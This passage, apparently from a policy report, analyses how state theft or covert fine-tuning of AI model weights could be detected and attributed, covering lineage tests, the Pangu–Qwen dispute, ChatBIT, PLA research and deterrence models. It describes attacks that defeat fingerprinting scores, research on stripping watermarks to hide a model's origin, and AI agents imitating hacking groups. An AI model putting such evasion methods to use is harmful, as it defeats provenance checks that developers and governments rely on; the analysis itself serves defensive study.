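The checks probably aren't independent, since whatever defeats one may defeat the rest. Asking more questions would not have helped the eight methods that failed completely.

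Results from 2026 are better for weight comparisons, though researchers have tested them less severely. *Training Leaves Traces* reports that its score stayed the same when models were disguised without changing their answers, while a simpler measure lost more than 93% of its signal on fine-tuned models from four public families. The paper also describes a direct attack on the score, using a very small network. Lowering the score to the level of an unrelated model raised the network's error by 1.5%, and lowering it reliably below that level raised the error by 12%. A ministry that wanted a national chatbot could probably accept a 1.5% increase in error.

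Nobody seems to have published results for a lineage test against an opponent with a state's resources. modelDNA's developers exclude anyone able to retrain a model on a large scale, and the method that compares refusals has not been tested against a targeted attack. A well-funded thief who knew which test to expect would have a fair chance of beating it. Beating several kinds of test at once would be harder, especially if the thief had published the weights.

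### Pangu and Qwen

The best-known public dispute over a lineage test involved two Chinese companies, Huawei and Alibaba. According to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE as an open model on June 30, 2025. Within days, a group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), argued that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, which means converting an ordinary model into one that uses only some of its parts for each token.

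Yoon and colleagues measured how widely the numbers varied in four weight matrices in every layer, all from the attention mechanism, which relates words in a text to one another. They plotted that spread from the first layer to the last and compared the curves between models. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

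The best supporting evidence was a known case in which Qwen's developers had upcycled one of their own older models, and its curves remained similar afterwards. However, some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, not far below the figure for Pangu. The spread may also change gradually from layer to layer, so two smooth curves could match quite well by chance. modelDNA later adopted the same measure but combined it with three others.

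The accusers also pointed to a 2024 copyright notice from the Qwen team in Huawei's published code as evidence, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the business news site TMTPost. The notice suggests Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, which is different from reusing its weights.

On July 5, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had made Pangu by further training another company's model and said it had followed the licences for any open-source code, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*. Alibaba did not immediately comment, and Reuters couldn't find out who was behind HonestAGI. The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from GitHub, a code-sharing site, though an archived copy survived.

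*modelDNA* states that no neutral party could rerun the numbers. Both models were available to download, so the obstacle seems to have been the missing analysis or the lack of anyone with the authority to settle the matter. Li (2026), in *Huawei Ex-Staff Draw Capital as AI Agent Startup Secures Angel Funding*, reports that the lab's director, Wang Yunhe, told colleagues at the time that Pangu was not developed entirely from scratch. Wang said that its open-source components came from public sources and infringed nobody's rights. Wang's account is hard to reconcile with a claim to have built everything independently, but it doesn't establish that the components included Qwen's weights.

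The accusation had small visible consequences. It drew international press coverage and Huawei had to answer it in public, but no lawsuit or official penalty appears to have followed. Wang was still leading the Pangu project when Huawei announced another open release in March 2026, and resigned that month. DIGITIMES reported that the resignation revived scrutiny of the dispute, but there is no public evidence that the dispute caused Wang to resign. By June, investors had valued Wang's new company at $100 million.

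Exposure had more effect in 2024 on Llama3-V, which was derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper credit. Nasery, Contente and colleagues note that public scrutiny, including tests of Llama3-V's answers, eventually led to its withdrawal. Neither case is a good guide to what would happen after a state stole a closed model. Alibaba had already given Qwen2.5-14B away, so it had less reason to pursue Huawei than OpenAI would have to pursue someone who had broken into its servers.

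### The parent and the thief

Even an undisputed match may have an innocent explanation, because two models can both descend from a third. Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, for example, so another company's Kimi derivative might match Composer 2 even if nobody stole from Cursor. Investigators would have to rule out a common open ancestor before treating a match as evidence of theft.

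Even if they ruled it out, they would still not know how the holder got the stolen model. The holder might have broken in, bought the file, received it from an intelligence service, or downloaded it after a leak. In January 2024, an anonymous account posted a leaked Mistral model on Hugging Face, where any visitor could have downloaded it.

A lineage test gives the same result in all these cases, so it can't distinguish them. Suppose investigators think that a company, if it has the model, is twice as likely to have stolen it as to have bought it. A positive test may make them certain that the company has the model, but they should still think theft only twice as likely as purchase. A government could punish the company for using a model it should have known was stolen, much as courts punish people who handle stolen goods. That might discourage buyers, but it would do less to discourage a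 state that had supplied the model through a middleman.

A developer could narrow the search for the source of a leak by putting a different marker in each copy of the weights. If Mistral had done this for customers with early access, the marker in the leaked file could have identified the customer whose copy it was. A close match to one unreleased version might show roughly when the theft happened and which servers held the file at the time. But tracing a leaked copy to a customer would not establish who took it, since the customer may also have been a victim.

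## How secret use and covert fine-tuning could come to light

Companies that host AI models can see much of what foreign militaries do with them. In September 2026, *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Anthropic's model had coded 16 tools for suppressing air defences, aimed at Taiwan. If the researchers had secretly used a stolen copy, neither Anthropic nor a lineage tester would have seen any of this.

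Secret use or covert fine-tuning could still come to light through traces of the break-in, people who know about it, documents, captured machines or the model's output. But some of this evidence would prove a theft without showing what the thief did with the model, and some would show military use without showing where the model came from.

### Traces of the break-in

The victim's logs are probably the most likely first evidence. They could show that somebody copied the weights, and the intruder's tools might point to a known group, but the logs would not show how the thief used the model. Fireworks AI took about a month to report that intruders had reached weights, and a state's theft could take longer to emerge because some espionage groups stay hidden in a network for years. A company can publish its logs without endangering a spy, but the attackers then learn how they were detected.

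Investigators sometimes find the attackers' servers too. In June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code, attack scripts and the operators' logs, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). The Chinese operators had used Anthropic's Claude Code and a DeepSeek model to rework attacks and write phishing pages. Stolen weights might well pass through rented servers like these on their way to the thief. Finding the weights there unencrypted would give investigators much better evidence than a login record, but a careful thief would encrypt the file and delete it after the transfer.

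Hackers can also operate for many years. Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology writes in *Dark models* (2026) that a Chinese contractor group, which the FBI calls QTFY, operated from May 2018 until June 2026, and that the US Justice Department seized its domains that August. The FBI may have known about the group long before then. Still, if an AI laboratory learned of a theft eight years late, the stolen model would already be obsolete.

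Evidence of one campaign may also be scattered among many victims. In *The Cyber Gap*, Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue, partly for this reason, that the United States needs to build shared visibility into Chinese hacking.

### People and intercepted messages

A spy, a defector or an intercepted conversation could reveal both the theft and the use. It might happen within weeks or never.

An informant could help identify a stolen model without smuggling out terabytes of data. If the state had kept the file unchanged, the informant could copy down its hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file's contents, and the developer could compare it with the hash of its own copy. Fine-tuning or converting the file would change the hash, but a sample of the weights might still be enough, since modelDNA needs only a few hundred megabytes from a seven-billion-parameter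 model. An informant who could only use the model might type in one of the developer's secret passphrases and remember the answer. Lineage tests could therefore be useful even against a model used only internally, if a spy could reach it. This is an inference from how the tests work, and there seems to be no public example.

Using a test result is harder than obtaining it, because disclosing the details can expose the source. If only 20 people can use the secret model and Washington announces that it failed a passphrase test, the thief's security service can question all 20. Governments can instead publish their conclusion and keep the evidence secret.

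The US Treasury did something like this on December 31, 2024, in *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*, which announced sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation working with Russian military intelligence, the GRU. The centre had built its own server to generate election disinformation because foreign hosting companies would have blocked the work. Treasury said the GRU had helped pay for the server and the rent of the apartment that housed it.

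Treasury didn't explain how it knew about the rent. It might have had an informant, bank records or intercepted messages, and the GRU couldn't tell which from the announcement. But Treasury was imposing sanctions under American law and didn't need to convince a sceptical foreign government. A public accusation that a state had stolen a model would be easier to dismiss if the accuser withheld all the evidence.

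### ChatBIT and weights without a break-in

Covert fine-tuning of a lawfully downloaded model involves no intrusion to trace, so exposing it requires showing what the holder trained the model to do. In the best-known case, the people who fine-tuned the model published a paper about it.

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military chatbot built on an early version of Meta's Llama. Two of their three institutions came under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They had fine-tuned the model to process intelligence and answer questions for military decision-makers. About five months later, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report, brought the paper to wide attention. No lineage test was needed to identify the base model because the researchers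 had named Llama themselves.

Meta's terms ruled out military use and espionage, so the paper was good evidence of a forbidden purpose. But it was weak evidence that a working military system existed, because the researchers didn't say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service and had used only 100,000 military dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called that amount "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what they had achieved.

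It is also unclear which Llama the ChatBIT team used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, which is when Meta released the original Llama. Meta had offered the original only to approved researchers before it leaked, so if the team used that one, they may not have held the weights lawfully.

As far as the public record shows, little happened to the ChatBIT researchers, and there was no lawsuit or sanction over the model. Meta said any use by the PLA was unauthorised, but Pomfret and Pang noted that Meta had few ways to enforce its terms on a model anyone could download. The Pentagon said it would keep monitoring competitors' abilities.

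The clearest change was that Meta let the American side use Llama as well. On November 4, 2024, Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) reported that Meta had approved its use by more than a dozen agencies and contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. AIhub's *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (2024) notes that the announcement came three days after the Reuters story and that the exception reportedly extended to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Arrangements with that many organisations probably took longer than three days, so the Reuters story may at most have affected when Meta announced them.

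### What Chinese military researchers publish

Chinese military researchers continued to write about American models after ChatBIT was exposed. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* described new examples from a Reuters investigation, which AsiaOne carried as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The investigation drew on more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more cases.

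Most of these researchers were distilling models, not copying weights. In one paper, members of PLA Unit 96941 wrote that outside models were unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. AsiaOne describes the code as sensitive, though presumably the researchers didn't send OpenAI anything they considered classified. Although Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system to monitor social media.

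Even when outsiders have the papers, they can't always tell who is using a model. Reuters called Unit 96941 a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) thought it might belong to the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles, because that force's unit numbers start with 96.

A government can quote a published paper without putting any source at risk, but papers come out late. Cheung estimates that one to two years pass between the work and its publication, so the papers mostly describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024. By the time a paper about a stolen model appeared, the thief would have had most of the benefit.

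Such a paper might never appear. Researchers could name GPT-3.5 because many people had access to it, but a team with stolen weights would be unlikely to disclose them. Cheung argues that Chinese institutions have reason to conceal even distillation, because it undercuts the country's claims to technological self-reliance.

Some military researchers are already studying how to hide a model's origin. Cheung describes a paper from the PLA Cyberspace Force and its Information Engineering University on removing watermarks, hidden marks that can reveal where a model came from, while keeping the abilities learned from the original. Another paper Cheung cites, from the University of Science and Technology of China, is weaker evidence. Its title and Cheung's own note indicate that it is about getting a tampered model past the checks in a system where many parties train a model together, although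 Cheung presents it as an attempt to hide a model's origin.

Patents can help show which models a state uses. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* drew partly on patent applications and judged that the PLA and Chinese defence companies had very likely built intelligence tools with models from developers including Meta and OpenAI.

Procurement notices can appear sooner than papers, because a military unit publishes them before it buys. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* analysed thousands of AI-related notices that the PLA published over three years. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". That May, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to support modelling research with "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's Qwen-32B.

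The laboratory's request may also reveal a breach of Meta's licence. DeepSeek built its best-known model of that size on Llama, so the laboratory was probably asking to use a Llama derivative for military research. Its staff may not have thought of the model as American.

A procurement notice proves that a unit wanted something, not that it received or used it, and McFaul and Bresnick caution that the documents can't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. No sensible official would name a stolen model in a notice seeking help with it. But the unit might still advertise for chips, and an order much larger than its declared model needed would give foreign intelligence agencies a reason to look more closely.

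### Captured equipment

Some military models have to run on machines that an enemy might capture. AsiaOne mentions a 2024 paper from the PLA's National University of Defence Technology about shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, so that the drone could help with navigation and targeting even when its communications were cut. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated naval operations.

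If investigators recovered such a drone and could decrypt its memory, they would have the model's weights and could compare them directly with those of a suspected parent model. They would also know what the model was for. Their government could put the drone on display without exposing a spy. But the evidence might not turn up until a war or a lucky crash, which would be too late to deter the original theft.

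A leading model that fills two terabytes is also much too big for a small drone. The drone might carry a smaller model distilled from it, but comparing weights would not reveal the connection. A small open model is more likely to be found and traced this way. An eight-billion-parameter Llama takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 4 gigabytes when compressed to four bits. Captured equipment is therefore more likely to reveal covert fine-tuning than the theft of a leading model, though there seems to be no public case of either.

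### Propaganda and stray sentences

The public can see a secret model's output even if the model is never released. The best example is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), Recorded Future judged that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely ran the sites with support from the GRU and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, which Treasury had sanctioned.

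The investigators worked out which models the network was probably using from several clues:

- One fake American news site had published a chatbot's reply by mistake, including a statement that the chatbot's knowledge ended in January 2023.
- Dougan showed a French television crew a script that called Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.
- At a round table in Moscow, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama and described asking the Russian news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models on.

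From this, Recorded Future identified two uncensored versions of Llama 3 as likely candidates. The identification relied mostly on Dougan's own remarks. The date in the stray reply didn't exactly match the March 2023 cutoff that the investigators gave for the Llama model, and models often get such dates wrong. An intelligence officer who kept quiet and checked the articles before publication would have left very little evidence.

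After earlier reports had exposed the CopyCop network, Recorded Future (2024) found fewer traces of AI in its articles and took this as a sign that its operators wanted to hide their use of language models. Their later mistakes show that they didn't fully succeed. Recorded Future suspected that removing a model's safeguards had made it worse at following instructions, which would make such mistakes more common. A thief who removed the safeguards from stolen weights could have the same problem, although a stronger model might still follow instructions better.

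A developer that trained a statistical pattern into its model's writing before the theft might also be able to look for that pattern in suspicious articles, without querying the model. Heavy editing, or rewriting by a second model, would probably make the pattern much harder to find.

A government loses little by publishing this kind of evidence, because the articles are already public. But CopyCop kept operating after Treasury exposed its server in December 2024, and it set up at least 200 new websites in the months after March 2025.

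### Malicious code and Lee's argument

Hacking leaves evidence on victims' computers, and security companies can often publish it within weeks. But investigators can learn little from malicious code about which model helped to write it. In February, CNAS (2026) noted that the US government had no systematic way to tell whether a cyberattack had resulted from new AI capabilities or ordinary methods. If a state's hackers suddenly improved after stealing a model, investigators might conclude that the state had hired better hackers.

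Lee argues that AI is making Chinese operations harder to trace. American companies watch for misuse of their models and report what they find. The companies behind Chinese models do not report such incidents, so hackers who use those models attract less attention. One of Lee's examples is an attack on Taiwan's government in early July 2026. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security company Dream, which described the attack, could not determine which model the agents had used.

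The same argument is stronger for a stolen model, because no provider would be monitoring it. If Dream couldn't name the model behind such a large attack, investigators would have little chance of recognising stolen weights from a few pieces of malicious code.

Lee's examples are less convincing as evidence that AI hides the state responsible. The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 still linked a surge in attacks to state-affiliated Chinese groups and identified DeepSeek as one of the models they used. QTFY lost its scanning and relay platforms because they depended on domains that American authorities could seize. An AI agent also needs servers, accounts and somewhere to send stolen files, and any of these can expose its operators.

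*China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) provides better evidence for Lee's worry. Analysts often connect attacks by finding the same code in them. The security company Bitdefender studied seven families of spying software from a group it calls SilkParasite, which targets governments in Central Asia. Two of the families used different programming languages and communication methods but had much the same overall design. Bitdefender suspected that the group had written one specification and used an AI tool to build it twice.

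If hackers can easily rewrite their tools for each target, analysts will find fewer matches. But Bitdefender still connected all seven families to one group, which it linked to China with medium confidence. The software also contained leftover test functions and placeholder encryption keys, which suggested that AI had helped to write it but didn't identify the model. Hackers who use AI may therefore leave new kinds of traces, at least until they learn to remove them.

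### What a careful state could hide

A careful state could prevent almost all leaks through papers and procurement notices by classifying the work and buying equipment through cover companies. It could keep a stolen model off drones and other exposed hardware, and have people check and rewrite the model's output, though this rewriting would slow propaganda and large-scale hacking. The break-in is harder to hide, because some of the evidence sits on the victim's computers, where the thief may not be able to delete it.

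Exposure through people is the hardest to prevent. The state can let fewer people use the model, for example ten trusted analysts instead of a thousand, but then it gets less out of the theft.

Some invented numbers show how much care might matter. Suppose that each year a careless state runs a 20% risk of exposure through the break-in, 10% through people, 25% through documents, 20% through the model's output and 1% through captured equipment. If these risks are independent, the chance of exposure in a year is

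1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.99 ≈ 0.57.

A careful state might cut the risk to 5% from the break-in, 8% from people and 3% from outputs, and remove the other two. Its chance of exposure would then be

1 − 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.97 ≈ 0.15,

and about half of that would come from people. Even this overstates the danger to the thief, because another government may learn the secret and decide not to reveal it. If that happened half the time, the chance of public exposure would be under 8% a year.

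We can't judge from the public cases whether 15% is about right. They involve people who published papers, gave interviews or left their servers open. None involves a state running stolen weights, but a state that had hidden such a model well would not appear among them.

With the same invented figures, a careful state that secretly fine-tuned a lawfully downloaded model would face about an 11% risk of discovery, because there would be no break-in to find. It would also have less to fear from exposure. The ChatBIT researchers described their work publicly, and Meta could do little more than call it unauthorised.

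## How uncertain attribution changes an attacker's decision

A state considering stealing model weights has to guess whether the victim will notice, whom the victim will blame and whether it will retaliate. The victim might also blame it for another state's theft, and a state that expects punishment whatever it does has less reason to hold back. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models these problems mathematically. The paper was motivated by cyberattacks and doesn't discuss AI models, so applying its results to stolen weights and lineage tests is an inference.

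### Three kinds of mistake

The model has several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender sees only a signal, not the decision itself. The signal represents all the defender's evidence, such as which computers someone entered, where the servers were and the style of the malicious code. One possible signal is that everything looks normal. The defender then chooses whether to retaliate, and against whom.

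Baliga and colleagues distinguish three mistakes and give real cases of each:

- A false alarm is an attack that the defender perceives but that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be after its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack.
- Detection failure means missing a real attack. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, bad engineering or sabotage by their own people.
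- Misidentification means blaming the wrong attacker. In 1998 the United States blamed Iraq for intrusions that came through Abu Dhabi, and sent a strike team there. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

A lineage test could raise a false alarm by wrongly linking an independently built model to a stolen one, or fail to detect a derivative that the thief had altered heavily. Since a match doesn't identify the thief, a government could also blame the wrong state. A better test would reduce false alarms and some detection failures, but it would do little to prevent misidentification.

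### The gain that makes theft worthwhile

Suppose that retaliation would cost the attacker 1, and measure its gain from attacking on the same scale. For each signal, let

- *a* be the chance that the defender sees the signal if this state attacks;
- *b* be the chance that the defender sees it if nobody attacks;
- *t* be the chance that the defender then retaliates against this state.

The state attacks if its gain is greater than the cutoff

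Σ (*a* − *b*) × *t*,

where Σ means adding up the results for all the signals. The cutoff is the amount by which attacking raises the state's chance of suffering retaliation. The formula subtracts *b* because the state would have suffered some retaliation through false alarms anyway.

The defender begins with an estimate, *g*, of the chance that the state attacked, and updates it after seeing the signal. With only one suspect, its belief in the state's guilt becomes

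*ga* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*).

With more suspects, the denominator also includes the chance that each of the others attacked and produced the same signal. The defender gains *y* from retaliating but loses 1 if the state is innocent, so it retaliates when *y* is greater than the chance of innocence given the signal.

Some invented numbers show what this could mean for a thief. Suppose there is one suspect and one alarming signal, which appears by mistake 1% of the time, and the defender starts by putting the chance of theft at 5%. If the thief releases the stolen model, the signal appears 90% of the time and the defender retaliates after half of such signals. The cutoff is

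(0.9 − 0.01) × 0.5 = 0.445,

so the theft pays only if the gain is more than 44.5% of the cost of retaliation. The defender's belief in the thief's guilt is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.83.

If the thief uses the model in secret, suppose the signal appears only 10% of the time and the defender retaliates after 30% of such signals. The cutoff falls to

(0.1 − 0.01) × 0.3 = 0.027,

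so a gain of just over 2.7% of the cost of retaliation is enough. The defender's belief in guilt is about 0.34, which means that it thinks the suspect is nearly twice as likely to be innocent as guilty.

The retaliation rates of 50% and 30% are assumptions. In the full model they depend on what the defender believes, and the 5% would rise if theft greatly benefited the attacker. But the low cutoff for secret use doesn't depend much on the 30%. Retaliating after every signal would raise the cutoff only to 9%, because nine in ten thefts would produce no signal.

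In the earlier two-option calculation, these rates would make releasing the model worthwhile only if its public uses added more than 0.42.

Reducing false alarms would increase the defender's confidence more than it would deter secret use. If the false-alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, a signal of secret use would raise the belief in guilt to 0.84 instead of 0.34, and a government could accuse the thief much more confidently, but the cutoff still couldn't exceed 9.9%.

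### How one aggressive state shelters others

When there are several potential attackers, Baliga and colleagues found that if one becomes more aggressive, the others attack more too.

Suppose the United States learns that someone has stolen a model, and the evidence fits two states equally well. If it thought beforehand that each had a 5% chance of attacking, it will now think each is 50% likely to be the culprit, ignoring false alarms. Now suppose the first state becomes more aggressive and its chance of attacking rises to 15%. The same evidence then makes the first state 75% likely to be the culprit and the second only 25% likely. If the United States would retaliate on a 50% suspicion but not on a 25% one, the second state can steal with less fear of retaliation.

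The process has a limit, because if the second state also tripled its attacks, suspicion would again be split evenly and that state would lose its cover. Baliga and colleagues prove that their model always has a single equilibrium. In many models of crime waves, by contrast, each extra crime stretches the police and makes the next one safer, so the same city could settle at either a low or a high crime rate.

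A defender that watches only its main rival gives other states an opportunity. If American officials assumed that China was behind every theft of weights, North Korea would have less to fear from stealing them. Wolitzky told MIT News that focusing on the most likely culprits could be a big mistake.

*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019), an essay for policymakers, recommends concentrating on the most deterrable adversaries, who are not necessarily the most aggressive. A deterrable adversary is one whose attacks are easy to attribute and who would suffer from retaliation. A company that wants to sell a stolen model abroad probably fits that description better than an intelligence agency does. Deterring such companies would also leave fewer suspects for other thefts, making those thefts easier to attribute. But this benefit exists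 only where different thieves leave similar evidence, and it might be small, because a company's chatbot on the open market does not look much like an agency's secret use.

### False flags

A state can also create the confusion on purpose. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already suspected of other attacks, including one on Sony Pictures.

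Baliga and colleagues extended their model to include an attacker that can imitate others. This attacker prefers to imitate states that are aggressive and easy to copy. It also prefers states whose attacks are usually easy to detect and identify, because the defender is more inclined to believe evidence that points to such a state.

The 2019 essay describes a hypothetical case in which Iranian hackers steal plans for an American fighter jet through a server in China, using North Korean coding techniques. The United States mistakenly blames China and disables its military networks for a week. China responds by causing blackouts around Washington, and the exchange ends with an American missile strike. Fear of such a mistake can also discourage retaliation against the real culprit. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) gives this fear as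 the reason the United States did not retaliate for Titan Rain, a series of intrusions into its military networks in the early 2000s. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but rogue Chinese civilians or another country might have been responsible.

AI may make it easier for attackers to imitate other hacking groups. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had AI agents imitate five known groups from Russia, China and North Korea on simulated networks. In the ten trials where the agents took over the network, 55% to 80% of their techniques appeared in the published profile of the group they were imitating. This doesn't show that they would have fooled an investigator, because hacking groups share many tools and investigators have other evidence, such as intercepted messages. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that AI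 might also improve attribution, since it can process large amounts of complicated information.

A lineage test could make a false flag more convincing even when its result is correct. Suppose a thief published a derivative of a stolen model through an account that seemed to belong to a Chinese company. The test would identify the parent model, and a hurried government might treat the match as proof that the company had stolen it. The thief would have to give the model away to do this, though, so a state would more likely plant false clues during the break-in.

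### How better attribution can backfire

Baliga and colleagues found that whether better attribution deters more attacks depends on which mistakes it removes. Reducing false alarms always helps, because each remaining alarm is better evidence of an attack. Detecting more attacks helps if the defender can reliably identify who carried out the newly detected ones, or if those attacks are no harder to attribute than the rest.

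Deterrence can even improve if the defender stops noticing some attacks. An attack that the defender can't attribute to anyone goes unpunished whether or not it is noticed. Noticing it, however, adds confusing evidence that makes the defender less sure about other attackers it might have punished.

By this reasoning, lineage tests are especially useful for clearing innocent models, since this reduces false alarms. They also help when a company openly runs a stolen derivative and investigators can connect the company to the theft.

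In one example of a harmful improvement, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Before the improvement, it misses a third of Israeli attacks. Evidence that points to Israel is right 76% of the time, and evidence that points to Saudi Arabia is always right, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Evidence against Saudi Arabia is now correct only 38% of the time, so Iran stops acting on it, and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Because some Saudi attacks look Israeli, evidence against Israel becomes correct only 62% of the time. Iran then stops retaliating altogether, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can.

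Something similar could happen if thieves sold stolen models across borders. Suppose Russian spies stole a model and sold it to a Chinese company. A better lineage test might show that the company's model was derived from the stolen one, which would look like evidence of Chinese theft. American officials who knew about such sales would be less sure of China's guilt the next time a stolen model turned up in a Chinese company, even if Chinese spies had stolen that one.

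Stronger proof can also backfire. Another example has one attacker. Suspicious evidence appears after 75% of attacks, and 25% of the time when there is no attack. In equilibrium, the attacker takes a quarter of its opportunities to attack. The defender then discovers a piece of code that only this attacker uses, which turns up after a quarter of attacks.

Finding the code proves guilt, so the defender always retaliates. But when the code is missing, other suspicious evidence is more likely to be a false alarm than before. The defender retaliates after such evidence only a third of the time, down from two thirds, and the attacker attacks at a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter.

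Planted markers could have the same effect. A developer that finds its secret passphrases in a foreign model has something close to proof. But a capable thief can often remove them, and officials who expect to find them may take their absence as a sign of innocence. A government that would once have acted on intrusion records alone might instead wait for a match it never finds.

These results depend on the assumption that attackers know roughly how good the defender's evidence is. Baliga and colleagues note that a defender can only benefit from improving its evidence in secret, although a secret improvement does not deter attackers.

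### Promising to retaliate

A government may threaten retaliation before a theft and then find it too costly or too risky to carry out. It can partly bind itself by publishing a doctrine or giving military commanders standing orders. In the model, when the defender can commit in advance, no attacker attacks more than it would without the commitment, and attackers usually attack less. But the best commitment doesn't always mean retaliating more after every signal.

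An example with one attacker shows why. The attacker gains either 0.25 or 1 from an attack. Ambiguous evidence appears a third of the time, whether or not an attack has happened. Strong evidence appears half the time after an attack and a sixth of the time otherwise. A defender that makes up its mind afterwards retaliates half the time in both cases. Retaliating on the ambiguous evidence adds nothing to the cutoff, because attacking doesn't make that evidence any more likely. The cutoff is therefore

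(1/2 − 1/6) × 1/2 ≈ 0.17,

and the attacker attacks even when it has only 0.25 to gain. A defender that can commit in advance promises to retaliate three quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after ambiguous evidence. The cutoff rises to 0.25, which cancels the smaller gain, and the defender punishes an innocent state less often.

A government might promise heavy penalties for stealing weights when a lineage test shows a match to a closed model and separate evidence identifies the thief. It might also promise to do nothing when its only evidence is that a rival's models have suddenly improved. A law that made the penalties hard to waive would be more convincing than a speech.

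In Baliga and colleagues' model, adding a harsher form of retaliation always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because an uncertain defender may use the milder one instead. For example, a thief who faced a 50% chance of landing on the Entity List would presumably be less deterred if the defender might issue a diplomatic protest instead.

Allies that want to punish a theft together must also decide how many of them have to agree. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models a coalition that votes on retaliation under a rule it has announced in advance. Suppose each of four members votes to retaliate with probability 0.8 after a real attack and 0.1 when there has been none. If their votes are independent, the rules compare as follows.

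| Votes needed | Chance of retaliation after a real attack | Chance of mistaken retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.998 | 0.34 |
| Three | 0.82 | 0.004 |
| Four | 0.41 | 0.0001 |

Aambø tried many combinations of probabilities for a coalition of four and found that a simple majority, three votes, usually gave the best balance. In that model, retaliation also wipes out the attacker's gain, but a thief keeps the stolen weights, so even a penalty worth twice the prize deters only if retaliation is at least 50% likely. A three-vote rule would meet that standard, but the unanimity NATO requires for its shared policies would not. Real allies share intelligence, though, so they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the three-vote rule would be less reliable than it appears in the table.

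### Claims that nobody can check

An attacker also has to judge whether the defender could seriously harm it. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) studies a defender that can claim to have powerful cyber weapons but can't prove it. Such weapons often depend on software flaws that the other side doesn't know about, so demonstrating a weapon makes it useless. The defender can't always be truthful in equilibrium. If attackers believed every claim of strength, for example, a weak defender would often have a reason to make one too.

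A defender's claims about its strength can reduce attacks even when they are only partly truthful. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019), a strong defender always claims to be strong and a weak one sometimes does. The probability of an attack is then 71.5%, compared with 77.2% when the claims carry no information.

According to the paper's formulas, the attacker attacks about 87% of the time after the defender claims strength and 41% of the time after it admits weakness, so the claims of strength are not what reduces the attacks. In this equilibrium, a defender that has claimed strength retaliates regardless of the evidence, so the attacker gains little by holding back. A defender that has admitted weakness retaliates only when the evidence points to an attack. A country that threatened to punish China over every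 suspicious new model could have the same problem.

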